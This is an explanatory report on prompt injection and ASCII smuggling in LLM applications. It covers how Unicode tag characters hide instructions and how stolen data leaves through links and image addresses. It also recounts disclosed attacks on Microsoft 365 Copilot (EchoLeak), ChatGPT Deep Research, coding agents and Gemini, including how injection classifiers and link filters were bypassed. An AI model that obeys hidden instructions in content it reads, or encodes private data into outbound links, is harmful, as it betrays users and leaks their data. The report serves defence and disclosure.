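# Prompt Injection and ASCII Smuggling in Applications Built on Language Models: How the Attacks Work and How Detection Is Attempted

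## How text reaches a language model and how instructions get injected

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The attacker gets the software to follow unauthorized instructions, either by typing them in or by leaving them in an email, web page or document that the software will later read. ASCII smuggling hides such instructions, or stolen data, in characters that software processes but screens do not show. Companies try to catch both with runtime detectors, which inspect text and actions while the software is in use.

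An LLM application is any program that assembles text, sends it to a large language model and uses the answer. Suppose a buyer at a small company asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier of cardboard boxes. The supplier writes that prices will go up by 4% in January and that deliveries will move to Tuesdays, then adds that any AI assistant handling the email should advise renewing the contract this week. Nobody at the company asked for advice about the contract, but the buyer may get it anyway, depending on how the application assembles its text and what the model does with it.

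### From an email to a row of numbers

The model receives a single text, with no separate channels for the buyer, the supplier and the mailbox. In the simplest case, as Microsoft describes it, the application joins the external text to the user's request and sends the result to the model.

Most real inputs have more parts. The system prompt usually comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which for the email assistant might cover its job and tone. The user's request follows, and then whatever the application has looked up, such as documents from a company archive or a tool's output. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as a mailbox search. An LLM application whose model can call tools is an agent.

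OpenAI (2025) published harmony, the full message layout for its gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a marker, a header that names the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The text starts with general facts such as the date, followed by the developer's request for a friendly tone, a list of available functions, and then the user's question. The model responds with a call to the weather function. The application runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a tool message, and submits everything again, including the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can continue from there. If the email assistant fetched the supplier's message with a tool, the message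 would enter at the same place as the weather result.

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode Standard gives every character a name and a number, called its code point. Capital A, for example, is U+0041. The standard has room for more than a million characters, and some, including the tag characters used in ASCII smuggling, are normally invisible on a screen.

A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes (University of New Mexico, *How LLMs read*, 2026). The model receives only each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. In one of OpenAI's harmony examples, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and it would also be 17 in a system prompt or a stranger's email. The role markers have their own numbers, with 200006 opening a message and 200007 closing it.

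### Why the tokens do not keep instructions and data apart

The markers show the model where the supplier's email begins and ends. OpenAI also ranks the roles, with system at the top and tool at the bottom, for when their instructions conflict. If the model always applied that ranking, the supplier's sentence would have no effect. But the model only learned to follow the ranking in training, and nothing in the token sequence forces it to do so.

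A chat model depends heavily on the markers it was trained with. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B started from the same base model but use different markers, and according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it, because a chat model, like every language model of this type, works by continuing a sequence of tokens.

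A more specific reason lies in the model's first step, which is to look up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. A conventional model has only one embedding per token. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, a word's embedding therefore contains no information about whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data, and the model has to infer that from context. Conventional computing can separate the two more firmly, because a system can mark regions of memory as non-executable.

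Zverev and colleagues then changed the architecture to test whether this mattered. The application declares which tokens are data, and the model first rotates the embeddings of those tokens by splitting each embedding's numbers into pairs and turning every pair by 90 degrees. The same word is therefore represented differently in instructions and in data. For the test, they took 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs and inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the input. A model scored well if it followed the extra instruction when it appeared among the instructions and ignored it when it appeared in the data.

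Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the standard architecture, depending on the model, without any training on attacks. The share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may not show gains of the same size. The result still supports the diagnosis. Telling a model which words are data helps, but the model must also learn to treat them as data, which it does imperfectly.

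*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models without such help judge the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its role label.

### Who supplies the instruction and who is harmed

The problem became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter. He had prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

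The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, calling it command injection.

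Willison was concerned that developers were building products by attaching whatever the user typed to a fixed prompt and sending the result to the model. He wanted an interface with separate fields for instructions and data. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already had these fields, and that injection through the data field still worked. This would be expected if separate fields do not give the model a reliable way to tell their contents apart. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable solution to prompt injection. In April 2023, he added to the first post that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the current architecture.

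In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, as in Goodside's examples, and the harm usually falls on whoever built or runs the application. This happened to a recruitment startup within days of Willison's post, when it released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users got the bot to recite its instructions, and one got it to announce that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work. It would also be direct injection if the buyer told the email assistant to ignore its developer and print its system prompt.

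The supplier's sentence works differently because the supplier never uses the assistant. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed the user was the one doing the prompting. Once an application retrieves outside text, an outsider can plant instructions where the application is likely to find them, and the person harmed is a user who did nothing wrong.

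Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the current page from a browser sidebar, and instructions on that page affected it even when a human visitor could not see them. They also warned that an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages might pass that data to an attacker, or spread the injected instruction to other people's assistants like a computer worm.

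Microsoft notes that a plain text file, a shared document or the output of a tool can carry an indirect injection. The attacker's gain depends mostly on what the application can do. If the email assistant only writes summaries, the buyer gets a bad summary, but an agent with permission to send email in the buyer's name might write to the supplier and confirm the renewal. Microsoft groups the serious outcomes into exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it, and actions that the user never intended. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has this kind of security impact, so one line of unwanted advice in a summary might well not qualify.

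Some cases are hard to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. The instruction arrives through the user's own input box, as in direct injection, but the website's owner wrote it and the user is the victim, so the case is indirect when classified by who supplies the instruction and who is harmed. A detector that considers only the channel through which text arrives would misclassify it as direct.

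Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example by inventing a scenario in which it has no restrictions. It raises the question of whether the model should produce the content for anyone, whereas injection raises the question of whether the person giving the instruction had the authority to give it. Advising a customer to renew a contract for cardboard boxes breaks no safety rule, and the assistant could properly do it if the buyer asked. So a model that nobody could jailbreak might still follow the supplier's sentence. The two attacks overlap because an attacker can inject an instruction that also aims to break the model's safety rules.

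### A formal definition

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) express the idea in symbols. The instruction for the task the user wants done (the target task) is s, the data is x, and the model is f. The application returns f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ means placing the second string after the first. In the example, s is the request for a summary and x is the supplier's news about prices and deliveries.

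The attacker has his own task, the injected task, with instruction s′ and data x′. He cannot alter s or the model, but only replace x with a compromised version x̃ = A(x, s′, x′), where A is his method of combining the three. The application then returns f(s ⊕ x̃). Liu and colleagues define an attack as a change to the data that makes the application accomplish the injected task instead of the target task.

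This covers Goodside's translations too, where the developer's prompt is s and the user's text is x. It also lets researchers measure whether the application carried out the injected task.

The word "instead" should be read loosely, though, because a summary that reports the new prices correctly and then recommends renewal does both the buyer's task and the supplier's. Liu and colleagues allow for an attacker who wants only a limited change to the correct answer. Such an attacker may be harder to notice, since the buyer receives a summary that looks complete.

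A second difficulty is that the definition applies only after someone has sorted the text into s and x. Suppose the buyer had written "read this email and do what it asks". The supplier's sentence would then arguably have the buyer's authority, so it would no longer be an attack. A detector that receives only the email cannot distinguish the two cases.

### How the risk ranks, and how the terms vary

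The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2023 and November 2024, according to Rijo. It is still first in the August 2026 edition. For that edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

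OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is difficult to check, because a stopped attack leaves no more trace in the public record than one nobody attempted. Injection's first-place ranking is best read as the opinion of practitioners. Experts and incident data agree better on excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third, and it would also allow the supplier's sentence to produce a signed renewal instead of just bad advice.

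Terms vary between sources, so figures from different companies may not count the same attacks. Microsoft calls direct injection a jailbreak in its security alerts and also uses the name cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) for indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues count bypassing a model's content restrictions as prompt injection, so their term includes much of what others call jailbreaking.

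The email security company Sublime Security departs furthest from common usage. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an email agent take some action, and "indirect" if it tries to mislead a security filter into passing a malicious email as harmless. The supplier's sentence is direct by that definition. In this report, both that sentence and text aimed at a filter are indirect, because the instruction comes from an outsider in content that the application reads.

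## How ASCII smuggling hides text in Unicode characters

The buyer in the cardboard-box example could have caught the supplier's advice by reading the email, but in January 2024 Riley Goodside demonstrated an injection that even careful reading would miss. The text pasted into ChatGPT looked simple but also contained instructions in invisible characters, and ChatGPT responded by calling the image generator DALL-E to create a picture.

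Security researcher Johann Rehberger explained the trick within days in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. In another post a few weeks later, *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, he named the technique ASCII smuggling, meaning the use of these characters to write and read hidden messages in plain sight. ASCII is the old character set that covers English letters, digits and common punctuation. Unicode contains an invisible copy of it in the Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, which was not originally intended for secrecy.

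### A block made for language tags

Whistler and Adams (1999), in *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text*, wanted a way to mark the language of plain text. Spelling checkers need this to choose a dictionary, and speech software needs it to pronounce words correctly. HTML could already label languages, but it uses the same characters for markup and text, so a program has to parse the page to tell them apart. Designers of simple internet protocols considered that too much work.

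Whistler and Adams therefore proposed a second set of characters only for tags. It had 97 characters: copies of the 94 printable ASCII characters and the space, one character to open a language tag, and one to cancel it. To label a passage as Japanese, a program would insert the opening character and then the tag versions of "j" and "a". Other programs could find or skip the label by checking whether a code point was in the tag block.

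According to the proposal, the tag characters "can only express tag values and never textual content itself". That was their intended use, but nothing technical enforced it. Because the characters copy all of printable ASCII, they can spell any English sentence. The proposal's security section is a single sentence reporting no known issues. This was reasonable in 1999, when software would either look for a language code or ignore the characters, and so would not have read a hidden sentence.

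The characters entered Unicode in version 3.1 in March 2001, according to the reference site EveryChar. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* says this way of tagging languages proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1. Whistler, Adams and colleagues announced in *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (November 2010) that the 1999 scheme now had "Historic" status, so that developers would not mistake it for a current recommendation.

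Deprecating a character discourages its use but leaves it in the standard, so the tag characters kept their numbers and stayed invisible. The Consortium lifted the deprecation from most of the block in version 8.0, expecting to find another use for the characters, and in version 9.0 it gave them one in emojis. Only the character that marks the start of a language tag is still deprecated.

### The mirror of ASCII and the flag of Wales

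Each tag character has the code point of its ASCII counterpart plus E0000, in base 16 (digits 0 to 9, then A to F). Capital H is U+0048, so its tag counterpart is U+E0048, and lowercase i is U+0069, so its counterpart is U+E0069. The word "Hi" can therefore be written invisibly as U+E0048 followed by U+E0069, and a program that lists code points can read the invisible version as easily as the original.

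Flag emojis use the same letters. Most national flags are pairs of special characters that spell a two-letter country code, such as US. Wales has no such code, so its flag is a black flag followed by a longer code in tag characters, which Microsoft lists in full:

| Code point | Character | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Waving black flag | Provides the visible base |
| U+E0067 | Tag letter g | Spells the region code "gbwls" together with the next four characters |
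| U+E0062 | Tag letter b | |
| U+E0077 | Tag letter w | |
| U+E006C | Tag letter l | |
| U+E0073 | Tag letter s | |
| U+E007F | Cancel tag | Closes the sequence |

A phone that recognises all seven characters draws a single Welsh flag, while software that ignores tag characters draws only the black flag. England's and Scotland's flags work the same way with different codes, such as "gbeng" for England. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, WhatsApp was the only platform that also supported a flag for Texas as of 2020.

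The formal definition is much broader than these few flags. *Unicode Emoji* (Davis and Holbrook, 2025) defines an emoji tag sequence as an emoji followed by one or more tag characters and a closing tag, and separately gives the rules for which sequences are valid. Software therefore has to check what the tag characters spell, as well as how the sequence begins and ends, to distinguish a flag from a hidden sentence.

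### Why the characters vanish on screen and survive everywhere else

To show a character, a computer needs a glyph, a shape supplied by a font. If no font has one, the computer usually shows an empty box or a similar placeholder. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* makes an exception for default ignorable characters, which include tag characters. Software that does not support a default ignorable character should draw nothing and leave no gap. Many characters in this group only adjust how neighbouring characters look or where a line may break, so a reader loses little if they have no effect, but a box in the middle of a word would be a nuisance.

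The rule affects only what appears on the screen. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a blog post from October 2024, shows this with a harmless file. In a browser, the file appears to contain an empty pair of square brackets. A short script that prints the name of every character reveals twelve more characters, which spell "Language Log". A byte-by-byte listing posted by one reader shows that each hidden character takes up four bytes and each bracket takes up one.

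Several other readers saw a row of accented letters and symbols between the brackets because their software had misidentified the encoding and displayed the bytes as Western European text. Mark Liberman, replying in the comments, thought it would be safer if browsers always displayed tag characters as gibberish.

Copying a passage copies all its code points, including invisible ones, so someone who pastes a paragraph from a web page into a chatbot also pastes any hidden text. Storage and transmission usually preserve these characters too. Whistler and Adams advised that programs that did not interpret tags should leave them unchanged, as they would any unfamiliar script. A mail server that deleted every character it could not interpret would ruin messages in Tibetan. Some software does remove tag characters, and Language Log found that the blogging system WordPress appeared to do so.

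The model's tokeniser also works from the stored characters. If it has no token for a whole tag character, it may be able to fall back on tokens for single bytes. In the Language Log file, the hidden "a" occurs twice, each time as the bytes 243, 160, 129 and 161. Because a letter always produces the same bytes, a model that receives them could learn in training which letter they stand for. Rehberger suspected that tag characters had appeared in training data. His post offers no direct evidence, but this would explain why models could read the characters without being deliberately taught to.

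Some applications do not pass the characters on intact. Microsoft notes that an application may remove tag characters before the tokeniser runs, and that the tokeniser may turn them into rare or unknown tokens.

### Present, decoded, obeyed

Suppose the supplier had written the advice about renewing the contract in tag characters. That advice would appear in the buyer's summary only if the hidden text reached the model and the model decoded it and then followed it. Reports of ASCII smuggling often treat these three steps as one, although each can happen without the next.

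Anyone can check for hidden text by listing the characters in the model's input, as Language Log did with its file. Tag characters do not prove there is a hidden message. They may belong to a Welsh flag emoji, and Microsoft has found phishing emails that used a single tag character to split words and get them past filters.

Decoding depends on the tokeniser and the model. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* reports that, in AWS's tests, models and the programming environments around them could interpret the same characters in very different ways. Some models decoded them well at an early stage. Joseph Thacker, an independent researcher who had analysed the technique, told Ars Technica in 2024 that he found it "mind-blowing" that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand the invisible tags. A chatbot that repeats a hidden word when a tester asks for it can decode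 the characters, but it may not follow a hidden instruction while doing something else.

Once a model decodes the supplier's sentence, it has much the same input as if the sentence had arrived in ordinary letters. The sentence still comes from an outsider and still sits inside the email, where the application put it. Tag characters have no special rank in the model's input, so they hide the sentence from people without giving it more authority. A model might even be less likely to follow the hidden sentence, either because decoding takes extra work or because hidden text looks suspicious. Only experiments can show how often models follow such sentences.

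Hiding the text lets the attacker avoid a human check. The buyer cannot notice the sentence while skimming the email, and a colleague who later tries to find out why the assistant recommended a renewal will see only a harmless message about prices and deliveries. Rehberger pointed out that this also weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve an action before the software carries it out. A person may forward, copy or approve a text without knowing what else is in it, so an approval screen helps only if it shows everything the model will read or send.

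### Instructions going in and data coming out

ASCII smuggling can carry hidden text into an application or out of it. Hidden instructions can enter through anything the application reads, and Rehberger lists websites, PDF documents, databases and customised versions of ChatGPT. AWS gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A message looks ordinary to its recipient but contains a hidden request to delete the whole inbox. When the user asks for a summary, an assistant with permission to delete messages might also delete the inbox.

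Goodside's demonstration used pasted text. If a stranger had prepared that text, the attack would count as indirect injection, like the attack through copied website text that Greshake and colleagues described. The user could not see what the stranger had added.

Models can also write tag characters, which lets an attacker hide data in a reply. Rehberger built a demonstration chatbot whose replies contained text that users could not see but a decoder could recover. The hidden text does no harm while it stays on the user's screen, so the attacker also needs a way to send it elsewhere.

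A link can send hidden data to an attacker. Suppose an injected instruction makes a buyer's email assistant look up a rival supplier's prices and end its summary with a link whose address contains them in tag characters. The link looks normal to the buyer. If he clicks it, his browser sends the whole address to the website, including the hidden prices, and the website's owner can decode them. He might have hesitated if the prices had appeared in ordinary digits. Rehberger demonstrated data theft through ASCII smuggling against Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability by August 2024.

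A model must be able to decode tag characters to follow a hidden instruction, but to smuggle data out it only has to write them correctly, because the attacker's software can decode them. An attacker can also use a visible instruction to get hidden output, or a hidden instruction to trigger an action that needs no hidden output, such as deleting an inbox. An application that checks only incoming email could therefore miss the stolen prices in the link, which is why Rehberger suggested removing tag characters from both input and output.

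### How styled-away text differs

Formatting can also hide text. The supplier could have written the advice in ordinary letters and coloured them white on a white background, or made them one pixel high. The buyer still wouldn't see the advice, but software would receive ordinary letters instead of tag characters.

Text hidden by styling consists of ordinary characters that only the formatting conceals. If the email assistant removes the formatting before passing the message to the model, the white sentence becomes plain text that anyone viewing the model's input can read. Tag characters remain invisible in that input unless the program displaying it has a setting for showing hidden characters.

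A defence against white text may not work against tag characters, and vice versa. A search for the word "renew" would find the white sentence but miss the version in tag characters, because U+E0072, the tag counterpart of "r", is a different character from "r". Removing the tag characters would delete that version but leave the white sentence untouched.

Tag characters can go anywhere Unicode text can, including a plain text file or a chat box, whereas text hidden by styling needs a format that allows colours or sizes, such as an HTML email or a PDF. However, the model receives the same tokens for text hidden by styling as it would for visible text, so styling should also work on models that cannot decode tag characters.

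### Other invisible characters

Invisible characters other than tag characters can also carry hidden content. These include zero-width characters, which take up no space, and variation selectors, which choose between different forms of the character before them. Neither group contains a copy of the alphabet, so the writer and the reader would have to share a convention for turning the characters into words. A model is therefore less likely to read such content unprompted.

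Both groups also have far more legitimate uses than tag characters do. In several Indian scripts, two consecutive consonants can merge into a combined shape. A zero-width joiner can give the first consonant a reduced "half-form", and a zero-width non-joiner can keep the two from merging. The Unicode Consortium warns that filtering out every joiner and non-joiner may erase distinctions that matter to readers of these scripts. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words.

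The zero-width joiner combines several emojis into one. The black cat emoji, for example, is encoded as a cat, a joiner and a black square, and a device that does not support the combination shows the cat and the square side by side, according to the Unicode Consortium. Variation selectors determine whether a symbol such as a pencil appears as a colourful emoji or a plain black character. They also distinguish variant forms of some Chinese characters and Mongolian letters.

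These uses make the other invisible characters harder to remove safely than tag characters. AWS notes that deleting every tag character turns a few flag emojis into plain black flags, which most businesses could accept. Deleting every joiner would break up many common emojis and could change how words in Indian scripts appear.

Private-use characters can also be invisible. Unicode leaves their meaning to whoever uses them, and software typically shows a blank if no font defines them. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes these characters in an entry on invisible Unicode, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces. The entry also covers prompt injections in emails and documents that look harmless.

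Unicode's maintainers have begun to reconsider the rule that makes ASCII smuggling possible. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a new category of "misplaced" characters. It would include any tag character outside a valid emoji sequence, any variation selector with no suitable character before it and, in most cases, an invisible character that repeats the one before it. They argued that software should show these as missing glyphs because hidden characters can be used in attacks, including cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection.

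Under that rule, the invisible "Hi" would appear as two boxes or similar marks, while the Welsh flag would look the same as before. People could see that something was there but would still need a decoder to read it. The rule would not affect a model, which does not receive the glyphs, and it would help users only in software that adopted it. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, a draft of the version planned for September 2026, included revised wording on variation selectors and related changes to the standard's section on security.

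## Vulnerability reports on deployed products

Security researchers supply most of the public evidence about prompt injection in commercial products, usually by attacking their own accounts. A researcher typically builds a working demonstration, reports it privately to the vendor and waits for a fix before publishing. The published write-up therefore describes the product as it was weeks or months earlier, and the data extracted in the attack is usually test data.

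### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024

The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Early in 2024, Johann Rehberger showed Microsoft how an outsider could use Copilot to steal that data. His account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, appeared that August with Microsoft's agreement.

The attack began with an injected instruction in an email or a shared document. When the user asked Copilot about the document, Copilot followed the instruction and searched for other emails without asking the user first. Rehberger had expected the injection to work, since prompt injection had no fix, but the automatic search surprised him. It meant that someone who could only send a document could influence which private emails entered the conversation.

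Copilot then wrote the data it had found into a link's address as invisible tag characters. When the user clicked the link, the data went to Rehberger's server. In his demonstrations, the links carried sales figures and one-time login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

The attack needed a click only because Microsoft had already blocked a method that worked without one. In 2023, Rehberger found that Bing Chat automatically loaded images from outside addresses, which could leak data as soon as an answer appeared. Microsoft fixed this after he reported it.

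Microsoft was slower to see the problem with tag characters. Rehberger first reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the severity would be higher if the characters formed part of a longer attack. On 10 February he submitted such an attack, which stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. In April it asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on the fix. By 2 July the demonstration had stopped working, and Rehberger presented it at a conference on 24 August.

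Microsoft did not answer when Rehberger asked how it had fixed the flaw. He noticed that Copilot no longer seemed to display links, which would have broken the attack chain at its last step. He had also advised Microsoft to stop Copilot from interpreting or displaying tag characters and from running searches automatically. Microsoft could block this theft without solving prompt injection, and he noted that Copilot still followed injected instructions after the fix.

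### EchoLeak, which needed no click

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, giving the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

In its one-sentence advisory, Microsoft attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and says it let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' much longer account. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attacker only had to send the employee an email, from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search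 could retrieve that email along with genuine company documents. The injected instruction then made Copilot select sensitive information from everything it had retrieved and put it in the address of an image. As soon as the answer appeared, the browser requested the image, sending the data with the request.

"Zero-click" here means that the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to use Copilot, and Copilot had to retrieve the email. Unlike the 2024 attack, EchoLeak did not depend on tag characters, because nobody had to decide whether to trust a link.

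The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, checked incoming content for injections but passed the email. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed some kinds of link. The web page would load images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could relay requests to outside servers. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, partly because good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. He would prefer detectors that look for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". Aim Labs had developed such a guardrail, so it had a commercial interest in that diagnosis.

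*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study by researchers who did not discover the flaw, recommends keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input. It also mentions reports that Microsoft had added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. But an assistant that ignored outside email could not help the buyer with the supplier's prices.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored it 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both assumed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of data integrity, which NIST did not. The scale predates LLM applications, and the two bodies evidently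 disagreed about the boundary between Copilot and the data it can read.

A year before EchoLeak, Rehberger had extracted emails from the same product, although his attack needed a click. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or let the attacker take only certain data.

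Willison expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches and writes reports, had all three when a user connected it to Gmail. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers reported the attack in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or company network might not have recorded it.

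That October, researcher Adam Logue showed that white text in an Excel spreadsheet could also lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak recent emails through a diagram when a user asked for a summary, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. The attack hid the text with formatting rather than ASCII smuggling.

### Coding assistants that read tag characters

A coding assistant reads a software project's files and can often run commands on the developer's computer, so a hidden instruction can do more damage through it than through a tool that summarizes email. In August 2025, Rehberger published about one report a day on AI tools. By the middle of the month, Willison (2025) had listed ten affected products and product families in *The Summer of Johann*. In the reports on Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Google Jules, the assistants obeyed instructions written in tag characters.

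In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions in harmless-looking text made Amp find a secret key on the developer's machine and send it out in a web address. He reported this on 14 June 2025. Sourcegraph, the maker of Amp, quickly applied the simplest fix, which as far as he could tell was to clean the input.

The Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor VS Code had over a million downloads. A file containing tag characters could make the assistant run an attacker's code, because Amazon Q allowed some commands without the developer's approval. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger acknowledges that hidden instructions worked less reliably than visible ones, because Amazon Q ran on the latest Claude models, which sometimes refused them. He reported the flaw on 5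 July, and AWS told him that it had resolved it by 8 August and would not issue a public advisory.

AWS published a bulletin after all on 7 October. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a version released on 17 July required the developer to confirm the commands in question. AWS added that the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file. The bulletin does not mention removing tag characters, which Rehberger had recommended. A confirmation step can stop a dangerous command even when the model has read a hidden instruction, provided the developer checks the command properly. It would not stop a hidden instruction from distorting output that needs no confirmation, such as the assistant's explanation of a file.

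Jules is Google's coding agent, and in this case the instruction came from an issue, or fault report, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone allowed to write an issue could add invisible text to it. When a user assigned the issue to Jules, Jules copied all of the text, made a plan, approved it automatically, added the attacker's function to the program and ran it. The function in the demonstration was harmless. A user could have seen the extra work by expanding the steps of the plan, but was not required to do so.

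Rehberger reported the problem in Jules on 26 May 2025. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* that it still worked on 15 August, after Jules had left its test phase. The problem arose because Gemini models responded to tag characters, which he had reported to Google in February 2024 and Google had accepted as a valid bug. The models of the time were not very good at following such text. Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, followed it often, so a weakness that had looked minor became useful to attackers without any change to the characters or the applications.

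Two of the three products got their ability to read tag characters from a supplier's model. Amp probably did too, though Rehberger had to guess which model it used. He had reported the behaviour to all the major suppliers, and by his account only OpenAI removed the characters before they reached its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that it was "unable to identify any security impact", according to a CSO article that CISO2CISO reposted. That answer is defensible for a model on its own, because a model that can only write text cannot run a command or leak a key. But every developer who builds on the model must then discover the problem and filter the input separately. Sourcegraph would not have had to fix Amp if the supplier had removed the characters.

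### FireTail's tests and Google's refusal

In September 2025, the security company FireTail tested several deployed assistants for ASCII smuggling. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot were not, and attributes the difference to some form of input cleaning. Cyber Security News described one test in which the visible text contained a request for five random words and the hidden text contained a different instruction. Gemini printed FireTail's name.

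Claude's good result and Rehberger's finding, weeks earlier, that Claude models followed hidden instructions inside Amazon Q can both be correct. FireTail tested Anthropic's own assistant, which may clean its input, while Amazon Q sent text to Claude models through software that AWS had written. A result for "Claude" or "Gemini" therefore needs to specify the application as well as the model.

Gemini can read a user's Google calendar and describe the day's meetings. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a test with a calendar invitation, which could display a plain title on screen while Gemini read out a longer one saying that attendance was optional. Hidden text could also replace the meeting's description, link and organiser's name. The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it arrived in the calendar.

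FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September, and Google declined to act. According to BeyondMachines, Google classified the problem as social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than breaking software. Android Authority interpreted this as leaving responsibility with the user (*Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw*, 2025).

Google's position is somewhat persuasive for the calendar test, because a false organiser's name does no damage until someone believes it, and anyone can send an invitation with a false name in ordinary letters. FireTail also warned that hidden commands in an email could make an assistant search the inbox and send out what it found, but the calendar test did not demonstrate that. A misread meeting title might not meet Microsoft's standard for security impact either.

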